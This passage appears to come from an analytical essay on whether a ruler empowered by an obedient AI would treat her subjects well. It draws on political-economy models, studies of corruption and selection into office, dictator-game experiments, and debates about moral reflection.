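This offers another answer to Dai's puzzle about the early Chinese Communist Party. Most of its young members may have been sincere idealists and remained so, while decades of civil war and internal purges brought an unusually ruthless member to the top. If so, the sincerity of a movement's members is poor evidence about the character of its eventual leader.

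The three groups in the table also overlap, because a person can be cruel and still have moral convictions. Stalin repeatedly risked prison and death for communism before he had any power to protect. The wish to hurt somebody is not rare among ordinary people either. *What is malevolence?* analyses a survey of more than 37,000 people, in which nearly 17% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. Many of them presumably wish most other people well. A ruler could feel the slight goodwill that Herd relies on and still do terrible things to the people she hates.

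### Who enters Swedish politics

The best data on selection are about ability. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) linked official records on the whole Swedish population to the more than 200,000 people who ran for municipal or national office between 1982 and 2010. About 50,000 of them won a seat.

The researchers also had military enlistment test results for men born between 1951 and 1980. A written test measured intelligence, and psychologists interviewed the better scorers to judge their potential as leaders. Nearly all the men took these tests at 18 or 19, so a high score can't be an effect of holding office. For both sexes, the researchers calculated an earnings score, which measures how much more a person earns than others of similar age, education and occupation. The table shows how far each group's average is above the population's, in standard deviations.

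| | Intelligence (men) | Earnings score |
|---|---|---|
| Ran but not elected | – | 0.19 |
| Elected to a municipal council | – | 0.58 |
| Mayors | 0.68 | 1.0 |
| Members of parliament | 0.84 | 1.4 |

As in the table of promotions, the difference grows at each higher rank, but here selection raises the quality of the people at the top. Family privilege doesn't explain this, because politicians also scored higher than their own siblings, by a margin 70–78% as large as their lead over the population, and their parents' incomes were close to those of the country as a whole.

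This is good news about competence but gives us almost no evidence about altruism. The leadership score summarised social maturity, energy, intensity and emotional stability, and a callous person could score well on all four. Ability makes a ruler more effective whether she wants to help people or keep them down.

Pay is weak evidence about motives. Most Swedish councillors keep their ordinary jobs and are paid only for the meetings they attend, and Dal Bó and colleagues cite research that found no indirect financial gain from winning a seat. Mayors score as well as the heads of companies with 25 to 250 employees but earn substantially less. These people evidently want something other than money, which could be better schools but could also be the status and influence that come with being a mayor.

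### Honesty and public service

Two studies of students came to opposite conclusions about who wants to work for the government. In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang (2017) had university students in India play a dice game in which they could earn more money by overstating their results. Students who cheated were more likely to want a government job. Cheating on the same task also predicted corrupt behaviour among government employees, so the game's results seem relevant outside the laboratory.

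*Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (Barfort et al., 2019) found the reverse in Denmark, one of the world's least corrupt countries. The more honest students there wanted to work for the state, while the dishonest ones cared more about money and preferred better-paid private jobs.

A simple example shows how both results can be right. Suppose a government job pays $30,000 and a private one $40,000. An honest graduate who would give up $15,000 a year for the satisfaction of public service values the government job at $45,000, so she takes it. A dishonest graduate who cares only about money values it at $30,000 and goes to the private firm. If officials can collect $20,000 a year in bribes, the government job is worth $50,000 to the dishonest graduate, so he applies for it. Honest graduates who would give up less than $10,000 a year for public service still choose the private firm.

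Because no one's character differs between the two cases, the difference in who finds the job attractive comes from the opportunity to take bribes. By the same calculation, raising official pay to $42,000 in the clean country would attract the dishonest graduate too. Barfort and his co-authors likewise expect higher public wages to bring in more dishonest candidates in Denmark. In a corrupt country, catching bribe-takers would change who applies as well as how officials behave.

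Hanna and Wang found that choosing the ablest applicants would leave the average tendency towards corruption unchanged. Attracting clever politicians, as Sweden has done, is therefore a separate achievement from attracting honest officials, as Denmark has done.

*The Distributional Preferences of an Elite* (Fisman et al., 2015) compares how Yale Law School students and a broad sample of Americans divided money between themselves and another person. Many of the school's students go on to powerful positions. The Yale students gave less weight to the other person's share relative to their own. They also cared much more about making the total large than about making the shares equal. Those who cared more about equality were more likely to take jobs at nonprofit organisations, so students continued to sort themselves by preference after law school.

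This seems to count against the level claim, but it may count less against expecting generosity from the ruler with the obedient AI. People who care about the total payoff give little when each dollar they give up brings the other person less than a dollar, and more when it brings him much more. Such people should be most generous in the ruler's position, where they could do enormous good while giving up almost nothing.

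None of these students was competing for lasting control of a country. A sensible wage policy can deter people who only want money from taking government jobs, but it can't deter people who want power from seeking supreme power. Altruists may seek it too if they believe they could do a great deal of good with it, but they would have to want it enough to do whatever winning requires. *What is malevolence?* warns that nearly all the data on how common malevolence is come from Western democracies, and that an autocracy may select for it so strongly that its frequency in the population hardly matters.

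### Whether patient altruists win in the end

In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider an argument that selection will eventually favour altruists. Most people would rather consume now than later. Someone who cares about all people equally, including those not yet born, has less reason to spend now and can help more people by investing first. She may also have more children for the same reason. Over enough time, people like her would own most of the world without coercing or persuading anyone.

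Suppose patient altruists own 1% of all wealth and reinvest everything, so their wealth grows 5% a year. Everyone else spends part of their returns, so their wealth grows 3% a year. The altruists would own 1.8% of all wealth after 30 years, 6.5% after 100 years, and 50% after about 240 years.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that patience can serve any goal. A person may want pleasure for herself in a thousand years as much as pleasure today, or may be saving to help a misguided ideology triumph. If such people start with 4% of all wealth and also grow it by 5% a year, they will always own four times as much as the patient altruists, whose share can then never rise above 20%. Altruists therefore benefit from saving only to the extent that they are more patient than others.

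Altruists are also at a disadvantage to misers because they want to help people who need it now. If the altruists in the example gave away 2% of their wealth each year, it would grow by only 3%, no faster than anyone else's. To gain power by saving, they must let people suffer for two centuries and trust their heirs not to change the plan.

Saving may be too slow a way for patient altruists to gain power. If a few people settle the most important decisions within 30 years, the altruists' share of wealth will have grown only from 1% to 1.8%. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that trade could be faster, since people who care mainly about the present might sell their claims on the distant future cheaply. But saving and trade both require someone to enforce property rights and contracts, which a ruler with secure power could ignore.

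Long-run competition can also favour things that hardly anyone wants. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi gives the example of farming, which spread because it fed more people per acre than hunting and gathering did. This allowed farmers to take land from hunter-gatherers, even though early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease. He imagines a distant future in which agents who use resources only to copy themselves gradually outcompete everyone else. Altruists would lose out in that future because they use some of their resources to help others.

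Assadi also describes how such competition might end. Values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. If a ruler never aged, or if AI systems enforced her wishes indefinitely, this turnover would stop. The traits that help someone win power at that moment would matter far more than the traits that bring success over centuries.

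## Whether rulers treat people well because they need them

In Plato's *Republic*, a shepherd finds a gold ring that makes him invisible when he turns it inwards. He gets himself sent to the royal court, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon, who tells the story, then imagines two such rings, one worn by a just man and the other by an unjust man. He argues that both men would steal and kill as they pleased, and that this would prove people are just only because they have to be.

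Glaucon doesn't believe this himself and wants Socrates to refute it. He also repeats a theory of where justice comes from. According to this theory, people most want to wrong others and get away with it, and most fear being wronged with no chance of revenge. People too weak to do wrong safely therefore agree not to wrong each other. Anyone strong enough to do wrong safely, such as a ruler with secure power, would be mad to join this agreement.

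The ring frees its wearer from punishment, but he still steals because he wants what other people have. The ruler with the obedient AI wouldn't fear her subjects or need anything from them. Throughout history, rulers have feared their subjects and needed things from them, which explains much of their decent conduct without appealing to altruism and may also explain much of their cruelty.

### The bandit who stays

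In the 1920s the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed the people in his territory heavily and kept much of the money. Most of them apparently still preferred him to the roving bandits his army fought. Olson (1993) explains why in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*. A roving bandit takes everything, because the next bandit will take whatever he leaves, but a bandit who stays can collect again next year, so he gains by leaving people enough to make planting worthwhile and by protecting them from other thieves. Olson compares him to a rancher who waters his cattle.

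McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. A ruler takes a share t of everything her subjects produce. She can spend an amount G on public goods, such as roads, courts and defence, that make people more productive. Each extra dollar she spends raises output by some amount, the marginal product, but she collects only t of the increase. She therefore goes on spending until

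t × marginal product = 1

A ruler who takes a third of output in taxes stops spending when the last dollar she spends adds three dollars to output. In *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, Azfar and McGuire (2001) restate the model and explain that, if taxes caused no waste, society as a whole would do best if she kept spending until the last dollar added only one.

Suppose output is 200·√G, where G is spending on public goods, and the ruler takes half of output but pays for all the spending. An extra dollar of spending adds 100/√G to output, of which she gets 50/√G. She stops spending when her share of the gain falls to $1, which happens at G = $2,500. Output is then $10,000. Her subjects keep $5,000, and she keeps $2,500 after paying for the public goods. Spending $10,000 would maximise output net of cost. A completely selfish ruler therefore spends only a quarter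 of the ideal amount, yet her country gets $7,500 of a possible $10,000 in net output.

Now suppose machines do most of the work, and people's output falls to 20·√G. The ruler gets back 5/√G from each extra dollar she spends, so she stops at $25. Her subjects keep $50 instead of $5,000.

She still spends a quarter of the ideal amount, which has fallen from 10,000 to 100, so she is no stingier than before. Her subjects suffer because they have lost 99% of their income and she has no selfish reason to replace it. If the machines earned her 100,000, she could replace all the lost income with about 5% of that. But she would get nothing back, so in this model she keeps the money.

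Concern for others is easy to add. Let k again be the value she puts on a dollar in someone else's pocket. Her subjects keep 1 − t of any extra output, so she now spends until

(t + k·(1 − t)) × marginal product = 1

The same formula describes a selfish majority in a democracy. McGuire and Olson show that such a majority takes less from the population than an autocrat would, because its members also earn their living in the economy they tax. If the majority earns 60% of the income left after tax, 0.6 replaces k. The table keeps the tax rate at one half throughout. In the full model, high taxes discourage work, which limits what even an autocrat will take.

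| Who decides | Spending if output is 200·√G | Spending if output is 20·√G |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish ruler | 2,500 | 25 |
| Ruler with slight concern for others (k = 0.1) | 3,025 | 30 |
| Selfish majority earning 60% of after-tax income | 6,400 | 64 |
| Ruler who values others' income as much as her own (k = 1) | 10,000 | 100 |

A ruler with a k of 0.6 would spend exactly as much as the selfish majority, so someone who sees only the budget can't tell whether the people in charge care about the population or merely share in its income. Azfar and McGuire add that a group with a large enough stake in the economy would treat people who have no political power as well as it treats itself, even if nobody in the group cared about them.

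A selfish ruler also behaves better if she expects to stay in power. Olson points out that an autocrat who expects a short reign should seize anything worth more than the taxes it will bring in before he falls. Suppose a farmer's ox is worth $500 and yields $50 a year in tax. A ruler who expects to last twenty years leaves the ox alone, while one who expects to last five takes it. So Herd could be right that safer rulers behave better, even if safety doesn't improve their character. But a selfish ruler loses this reason to behave well once the farmer's work is worth nothing to her.

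### When only a few supporters matter

Most rulers need some people much more than others. *The Logic of Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2003) argues that a leader's conduct depends largely on the size of her winning coalition, the group whose support she can't do without. She can reward these supporters with private goods, such as cash or confiscated land, or with public goods that benefit everyone, such as clean air or a working court system. As the coalition grows, she has to divide the private goods among more people, but not the public goods.

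Suppose a leader has $100 million to spend, which could provide clean water worth $500 to every person in the country. If she depends on 100 generals, she can give each of them $1 million instead, which they will much prefer to the water. If she depends on a million voters, she can give each only $100, so the water is the better way to keep their support. She would switch from bribes to water at 200,000 supporters, when each bribe falls to $500, and she could do so without caring about anyone's welfare.

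A small coalition can also be cheap to keep. If the leader picks her 100 supporters from 10,000 officers, a general who joins a coup may have only about a 1% chance of a place in the next leader's coalition. He will therefore settle for much less than his share of the budget, and she can keep the rest.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors illustrate the theory with Leopold II, who reigned in Belgium from 1865 to 1909 and personally controlled the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908. In Belgium he had to work with ministers and an elected parliament, and during his reign the country restricted child labour and gave all adult men the vote. In the Congo he needed only his agents and a small army. They forced villagers to collect rubber and ivory. When villages fell short, they took hostages and mutilated or killed people. Estimates of the deaths run into the millions, although nobody had counted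 the population beforehand.

Leopold presided over both Belgium and the Congo, so his character can't explain the difference in how people fared. But the comparison is imperfect, because the Belgian parliament passed the reforms, and Leopold could not have ruled Belgium as he ruled the Congo even if he had wanted to. Racism presumably made the cruelty easier too. His character protected no one once he could do as he liked, but we can learn very little from the case about whether he wished the Belgians well.

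The Congo also illustrates that being needed protects people only if they are worth more to the ruler when they live well. Leopold needed Congolese workers badly, which would have led Olson's rancher to take care of them. But Leopold's agents could force people to gather wild rubber at gunpoint without building them schools or clinics. Leopold also had reason to hurry, because rubber plantations elsewhere would eventually bring the price down.

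### Mayors who cannot run again

To measure how much accountability matters, researchers need officials who lose some of it while the rest of their situation stays the same. Brazil's mayors come close, because they can serve only two consecutive terms. In 2003 the federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and sending 10 to 15 auditors to each to find out what had happened to its federal money. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) uses the audit reports on 476 municipalities to compare mayors who could seek re-election with mayors who couldn't.

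They start from a simple model in which honest mayors never steal and corrupt ones weigh each opportunity against the loss of a second term. A corrupt mayor passes up an opportunity worth r if

r ≤ δ·(μ + E)

Here μ is what she expects to steal in a second term, E is how much she values holding office, and δ, which is less than 1, discounts both because she has to wait for them. If μ is $60,000, E is $40,000 and δ is 0.8, she will refuse a bribe of $50,000 in her first term but take one of $200,000. In her last term she will take both. Elections therefore restrain her only when the temptation is small enough. This is a worry for anyone who judges leaders by how they behaved in less important offices.

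The model also shows that when elections hold politicians to account more effectively, voters get better conduct but learn less from it about politicians' motives. Suppose 30% of mayors are honest, and the threat of losing office makes a corrupt mayor behave well 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a mayor who behaves well in her first term has a 42% chance of being honest. If the threat works 90% of the time, that chance falls to 32%.

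Auditors linked 5.5% of the audited money to corruption under first-term mayors, who could be re-elected, and 7.4% under second-term mayors, who could not. After adjusting for other differences between the mayors and their municipalities, Ferraz and Finan estimate that first-term mayors misappropriated 27% less. On the average federal transfer of about $2 million, a second-term mayor took roughly $55,000 more.

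Second-term mayors may steal more because they are more skilled politicians, having already won twice, or because they have had longer to learn how. Ferraz and Finan still found the gap when they compared them with first-term mayors who went on to win re-election, and with first-term mayors who had equal political experience. They also found it in places where the previous mayor had narrowly won or lost. They can't completely rule out learning, but it wouldn't easily explain why the gap depended so much on local conditions.

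In municipalities without local media, the chance of re-election reduced corruption by about 9 percentage points. Where there were local media or a public prosecutor, first-term and second-term mayors had similar levels of corruption, presumably because second-term mayors could still face disgrace or prison. The chance of re-election also seemed to matter less for breaches that voters would hardly notice, such as storing medicine badly or serving out-of-date school lunches.

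As far as the auditors could tell, most second-term mayors left most of the money alone. This is weak evidence of conscience, because these mayors had lost only one of several reasons to behave well. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, a later study of the same programme, estimates that municipalities had diverted 30% of the audited funds, a much higher share than the earlier study found, and that audits reduced corruption by R$567,135 per municipality each year. Brazilian mayors evidently still had something to fear from the federal government, which a ruler with secure power would not.

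### Ten dollars in a cardboard box

Laboratory experiments can remove accountability more thoroughly, although only for small sums. In ordinary dictator games the two players don't know each other's names, but the experimenter knows who gave what. Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues suspected that many people share because they don't want the experimenter to think they're greedy (*Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, 1991, published in a journal in 1994).

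They therefore designed a game in which nobody could know which player had given what. Each session had fourteen players, and a fifteenth participant handed out the envelopes. Twelve envelopes held ten $1 bills and ten blank slips of paper, and two held only blank slips. Each player took an envelope to the back of the room, opened it inside a large cardboard box, and removed ten pieces of paper, in any mix of bills and slips. All the envelopes therefore felt equally thick afterwards. A recipient who found only blank slips couldn't be sure the envelope had ever held money.

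Two thirds of the 36 players who had money gave nothing, and 84% gave either nothing or $1. Two split the money equally, and one gave away $9. The paper contrasts this with an earlier experiment in which pairs bargained face to face over $14. A coin toss or similar draw gave one person in each pair the right to walk away with $12, yet all twelve pairs agreed to split the money equally. When people won that right in a contest, and the instructions said so, only four of 22 pairs split the money equally.

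Hoffman and colleagues conclude that people share mainly because of what they expect others to think or do, and much less because of a private taste for fairness. This fits Dai's suggestion that people display altruism while it is useful. But about twelve players gave something when they could not get any credit for it, and Glaucon's argument implies that nobody would. *Hardnose the Dictator* (Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom, 2002) reports that people still shared about 40% of the time in later experiments with complete anonymity.

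In the box game, as in other division games, giving cost people as much as it brought the recipient. This probably makes them look more selfish than they would be in a ruler's position, but a ruler would also have far more opportunity to look away.

In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang studied whether people avoid learning how their choices affect others. In the simplest version of their game, a player chose between $6 for herself with $1 for her partner, and $5 for each of them. About three quarters chose the equal split. In another version, the player could see that one option paid her $6 and the other $5, but not what either would pay her partner. The $6 option was equally likely to be worse or better for him than the $5 option. She could find out for free by clicking a button.

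Nearly half the players didn't click. When the $6 option did hurt the partner, fewer than 40% chose the equal split. Many of those who didn't click would presumably have been fair if they had been shown the facts, since most players in the simple version were. They preferred not to know, which let them take the extra dollar without feeling they had hurt anybody.

Leopold never visited the Congo. A ruler whose AI managed everything would find it even easier to avoid learning what her decisions did to people, and she could tell the AI to leave upsetting details out of its reports. Her concern for others might be genuine and still have no effect, because she never asks about anything that would trouble her.

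### Rulers who need no workers or soldiers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies and governments have served human interests partly because they could not run without people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, companies and governments face less pressure to keep people healthy, educated and content, even if nobody sets out to seize power.

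Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a related argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), which compares AI to oil. Governments that live on oil revenue often invest little in their people, because that revenue doesn't depend on whether the people are educated. If AI did most valuable work, governments and companies could earn nearly all their income from it, and they would have the same weak incentive to invest in people.

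The McGuire–Olson model illustrates the economic half of this argument. In the model, a ruler who would spend 2,500 on productive people spends 25 on unproductive ones. Members of a selfish majority treat others well because they earn wages in the same economy. If they came to live on AI revenue instead, they would have less to lose by keeping that revenue for themselves.

The other half is about force. Past rulers needed soldiers to fire on a crowd, and the soldiers sometimes refused. Obedient machines would shrink the winning coalition towards nothing. Even the 100 generals would lose their bribes, because the leader would no longer need them. Bueno de Mesquita's theory predicts what leaders do to stay in power, so it predicts almost nothing about a leader who stays in power whatever she does.

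Not all oil states fit the pessimistic pattern. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it uses the income to support its citizens generously. Its government still answers to voters, so Norway is good evidence that democratic institutions can survive a windfall but weak evidence about how rulers treat people without those institutions.

In the Gulf monarchies, no election can remove the ruler. Several of these states give their citizens free health care and comfortable public jobs, although they hardly need the citizens' labour. They have often treated migrant workers much worse, despite needing them to build and clean nearly everything. Economic need alone would predict the reverse. Fear of unrest may explain the difference, since citizens are harder to deport and could cause much more trouble. Rulers may also care more about people they regard as their own. An obedient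 AI would remove the fear of unrest, so good treatment would then depend on which people the rulers cared about.

### Herd's reply from Russian serfdom

Herd agrees that rulers have treated subjects well when they needed their loyalty, and that a ruler with a loyal AI would need neither their work nor their goodwill. But he thinks the argument leaves out that needing people also led rulers to work them to exhaustion, tax them into hunger and send them to die in wars.

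Herd's main example is the last period of serfdom in Russia, when nobles controlled the peasants who farmed their land. He thinks most nobles mistreated their serfs for selfish reasons and few were sadists. Freeing the serfs would have ruined the nobles financially. Some of the worst abuses seem to have happened when a noble was close to bankruptcy and demanded more from his serfs to save himself and his family. Nobles also competed with each other for status, which they bought with what the serfs produced. A ruler who could get anything she wanted from machines would have none of these reasons to mistreat people.

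Olson notes that hunting and gathering societies had little or no reason to keep slaves, because a captive couldn't produce enough beyond his own food to make guarding him worthwhile. People became worth enslaving once farming let them produce a surplus. If AI makes human labour worthless again, rulers should lose this motive for oppression along with their motive for building roads.

Herd adds that incompetence caused many of the deaths under dictators. A Soviet regional party chief promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production, then had so many animals slaughtered that he crippled production for years. Good advice from a capable AI would prevent mistakes like this if the ruler wanted to avoid them.

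Herd's serfdom example is better treated as an illustration than as historical evidence, because he says that everything he knows about the period comes from asking AI systems. The example also weakens his case, since he thinks that nobles could have eased their serfs' taxes and forced labour with little loss of comfort, and most of them didn't. If relief that cost a noble $1 was worth $5 to a hungry family, a noble who refused it valued a dollar of benefit to the family at less than a fifth of a dollar of benefit to himself. Herd reads this as a small concern for others, which would do much more good if helping were nearly free, but the same behaviour is just as consistent with no concern at all.

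Some of the worst cruelty also had little to do with needing anything from the victims. The Nazi regime murdered millions of Jews while German industry was short of workers, so a ruler's hatred can outweigh the need for labor. In principle, a greater need for their work would have given these victims some protection, and abundance would not have made them safer.

Another of Herd's own examples, the United States wiping out Native Americans to take their land, points to a different danger. Settlers did not depend on Native Americans' labour, which made it easier to remove them. A ruler with an obedient AI may likewise have no use for her subjects but want the land, energy and materials that keep them alive. Herd expects such resources to be so plentiful that she wouldn't have to take anybody's. That seems plausible if her plans are modest or she can draw on other planets, but it is much less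 certain in the early years or if her plans would use up everything available.

### What could still move her to help

Herd and the people who worry about automation both think that rulers' dependence on their subjects has shaped how they behaved in the past, and both expect AI to remove it. Herd says that how a ruler who doesn't need her subjects treats them would depend entirely on her preferences. The two sides disagree about whether those preferences would be good enough without any outside pressure.

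A small formula shows what changes. Suppose a ruler can provide something that benefits others by b, returns s to her and costs her c. With the same k as before, she provides it if

s + k·b > c

Suppose a water system costs a ruler $1 million a year, is worth $20 million a year to the people who use it and raises her tax revenue by $2 million a year. She builds it even if k is zero, meaning she gives no weight to their welfare. If machines replace the workers and the extra revenue disappears, she builds it only if k is above 0.05. That is a low threshold, which many people who have given money to strangers would meet. But a ruler who valued strangers' welfare at 2% of her own (k = 0.02) would have looked excellent before the machines arrived, because she funded the water system, and would stop paying for it afterwards.

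If she also wants the land, she has to be much more altruistic to let its people stay. Suppose clearing the region would be worth $30 million to her. Supporting its people would then cost her $31 million in all, and she would let them stay only if she valued their money at more than one and a half times her own. Satiation would lower this requirement again, but only if she has also stopped wanting more land and energy.

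Rulers might also still have selfish reasons to keep people alive. Olson observes that autocrats have harmed their societies most by pursuing military power, prestige and larger territories, and comparatively little by spending on luxuries such as palaces and shoes. Machines can satisfy a desire for territory, but prestige seems to require people who can be impressed, and many rulers would also want company, worshippers or a nation to remember them. These desires would give a ruler a reason to feed her subjects and perhaps to entertain them, but no reason to let them leave or stop admiring her.

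Needing their subjects has also made rulers notice them, and being able to help easily is no substitute for that. Epidemics used to reduce tax receipts and famines the number of fit recruits, so even a ruler who cared nothing for her people had to find out what was wrong. A ruler who lives on what her machines produce could lose a whole province without her income changing, and she would hear about it only if she had asked to be told.

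## Whether reflection makes people more altruistic

A ruler can ask her AI how people in a distant province are doing and whether she ought to care about them. She could spend centuries on the second question, and the AI could give her every argument philosophers have made, as well as better ones. If such reflection would lead almost anyone to care about everyone, the values she held when she took power matter much less than they seem to.

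Herd expects most people who reflected in these conditions to end up with roughly "libertarian utilitarianism". Utilitarians want as much well-being as possible, whoever enjoys it. Herd's version is less demanding, because the ruler would still favour herself and keep plenty of resources for her own projects, but she would also want other sentient beings to be happy and free. He claims that logic leads people with ordinary human drives to this view, not that the view is objectively correct. He also doubts that many people could hold a grudge for centuries.

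For reflection to have this effect, four things must happen:

1. The ruler chooses to reflect on what she ought to value.
2. Her reflection is open-ended, so it could overturn what she now believes.
3. It leads her to altruistic conclusions.
4. She acts on them.

If each of the four steps has an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole sequence has a 41% chance. If the sequence failed, a ruler with decent values might still treat people well, but her subjects' safety would then depend on the values she started with.

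### Whether she ever asks

Herd thinks a ruler is unlikely to choose a dull or foolish future and never change her mind. One of his critics reads this as assuming a small chance each day that she asks the AI to help her become wiser, so that sooner or later she will. The critic objects that she might first make a request that sets her on a worse path, such as asking the AI to strengthen her faith or take away her doubts.

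Suppose that on any given day she has a small chance p of starting to reflect seriously and a small chance q of doing something that rules it out for good. The probability that reflection comes first is then

p ÷ (p + q)

If p is 1 in 10,000 and q is 1 in 40,000, she has an 80% chance of reflecting. If the two numbers are swapped, the chance is 20%, even if she lives forever. Unlimited time makes reflection certain only if q is zero.

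Herd expects q to be low, because a ruler who committed herself to a fixed path would give up freedom. That is plausible for a formal commitment, but people also lose interest in questions gradually, without feeling that they have given anything up.

### Advice on methods and advice on goals

In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people today would not want to follow moral reflection wherever it led. Some would find the idea senseless, some would expect their views to survive unchanged, and others would dislike the person it turned them into. Politicians already choose advisers who broadly share their outlook, and ask them how to put it into practice rather than whether it is mistaken. A devout ruler could similarly have her AI reason for the equivalent of a million years about how best to serve her god, without letting it consider whether the god exists.

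This may be the sensible choice from her point of view. Suppose she values her present plans at 100, and good advice on how to carry them out would raise that to 110. Open-ended reflection would give her the same advice, but with a 20% chance of replacing her goals with ones she now considers worthless. She therefore values it at 0.8 × 110, or 88, and asks only about methods. Even if the risk were 5%, she would value it at 104.5, still less than 110. She would choose open-ended reflection only if she also wanted to do what is best *de dicto*, whatever that turned out to be.

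People can refuse to act on what they would conclude after more reflection, for reasons that are not selfish. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone buying a birthday present for her partner. She may suspect that, after countless years of ethical reflection, she could no longer justify putting her partner's interests above a stranger's, but she might still buy the present.

The AI could try to explain the arguments to her, but they doubt this would often work. An argument that would persuade a much cleverer version of her after a million years may not persuade her now. They compare it to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

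### Where reflection leads

Reflection would probably correct many mistakes. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and a capable, honest AI could help them find out who is right. Moorhouse and MacAskill also think it very likely that AI will eventually reason about ethics better than any human can.

But a person can correct her mistakes in more than one way. Suppose a woman who loves her dog and eats pork comes to believe that pigs suffer as much as dogs do. She could give up pork, care less about dogs, or decide that what matters is her relationship with her own dog. Any of these would make her consistent, but only the first would make her more altruistic.

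Herd partly accepts this. He expects reflection to make a ruler's values more coherent, which he considers very good if those values are good on balance and very bad if they aren't. He also says some people really would prefer others to suffer and could still prefer it after reflecting. His prediction therefore depends heavily on most people having more goodwill than ill will to begin with.

People with different moral outlooks already agree about a good deal, including the value of health, wealth and freedom. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that they agree largely because they have hardly started to reflect, so their agreement now doesn't show that they would converge with more reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions. If the directions differ by 10 degrees, the two will be less than 2 metres apart after walking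 10 metres, but about 17 miles apart after 100 miles.

People with different ideas of a good life agree partly because health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of getting what you want will both build hospitals. Once technology allows them to redesign people, the first might aim for unbroken bliss in which nobody wants anything in particular, and the second could regard that as a disaster.

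The comparison assumes that the walkers keep to their original directions. If something drew them all towards the same place, walking further would bring them together. For people reflecting on their values, the obvious candidate is a moral truth.

### A moral truth might not help

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, people who reason well could converge on those truths. But the moral truth may not be close to what people already want, and Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that it would strike most people as weird or even alien.

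Whether the ruler would act on such a truth depends partly on how moral beliefs are connected to motives. Internalists hold that anyone who sincerely believes an act is wrong is thereby at least somewhat motivated to avoid it, while externalists hold that a person can sincerely believe this and have no such motivation.

If internalism is correct, the ruler will feel some pull to give up her palaces if she comes to believe that she should, so she has a reason not to find out whether she should. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a similar reason may explain why people don't want to hear a lecture about their duty to give to charity. Many players in the experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang likewise chose not to learn whether they were hurting their partners. If externalism is correct, the ruler can learn that she has been acting wrongly and carry on as before.

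Suppose instead there is no such truth, and what is right for a person depends on what she would want after reflecting in the way she thinks best. She should then find her conclusions easier to act on, because they come from what she already cares about. But there is little reason to expect other people to reach the same conclusions. To do so, even two convinced utilitarians would have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best, and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. They would also have to agree on how to reflect, including how far to trust their intuitions over a simple theory and how far to depart from their present views.

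This dilemma is a more serious problem for people who hope for a near-perfect future than for Herd. Moorhouse and MacAskill think small differences in values could lose most of what the future might be worth, so they need people's values to converge almost exactly. Herd's argument only requires most people to end up wanting others to be happy and free. For example, two utilitarians who disagree about the best kind of pleasure would still both stop a famine.

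Even so, his "roughly" has to cover a wide range of outcomes. A ruler with entirely altruistic motives might conclude that simple, blissful minds are the best use of matter and energy, and replace humanity with them. Herd expects shared human drives to prevent such results, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think those drives are much too weak to lead different people to the same detailed view.

If people's values diverge as they reflect, it matters a lot whether one person rules or many do. Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in trade between people with different values than in everyone coming to share the same ones. For example, a minority that cared about the welfare of digital minds could pay everyone else to treat those minds well. If one ruler owns everything, nobody has anything to offer her, so the outcome depends on the values she reaches through her own reflection.

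### Ethics professors

Ethics professors are one source of evidence on the effects of reflection, since they think about morality for a living, though without centuries to do it or a superhuman adviser to help. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) compares their conduct with that of other academics on 18 measures, such as whether they vote, answer students' emails and leave rubbish behind in conference rooms.

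Ethicists did no better or worse on 15 of the 18 measures. They did worse on one, which concerned missing library books. Among philosophy books off the shelf in university libraries, 8.5% of those on ethics were missing, compared with 5.7% of the others. The other two measures concerned charity and gave mixed results. When Schwitzgebel and Rust pooled 17 of the measures, ethicists broke the norm in question in 20.8% of observations, compared with 21.1% for other philosophers.

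*The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) draws several of its measures from a survey answered by 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. The ethicists held stricter views, especially on meat and charity.

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that regularly eating mammals is morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
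| Had eaten a mammal at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Said that a typical professor should give to charity | 91% | 76% | 75% |
| Reported giving at least 3% of their income | 66% | 42% | 63% |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating mammals, but only slightly less likely to have recently eaten them. However, 27% of ethicists said they never ate mammals, compared with 14% of the professors outside philosophy, so some ethicists had probably acted on their conclusions.

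The researchers also tested generosity directly by offering half the people they surveyed a $10 donation to a charity of their choice if they replied. Ethicists replied at the same rate, 59%, with or without the offer. Among other philosophers, the reply rate was 59% without the offer and 67% with it, although this group reported giving the least to charity. That difference is small enough to be chance, but it is a reason not to rely on professors' reports of their own giving.

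If reflection made people act more in line with their principles, ethicists should be more consistent than their colleagues. Schwitzgebel and Rust found no such difference overall. Ethicists' opinions about how much a professor should give to charity predicted their own reported giving less well than their colleagues' opinions predicted theirs.

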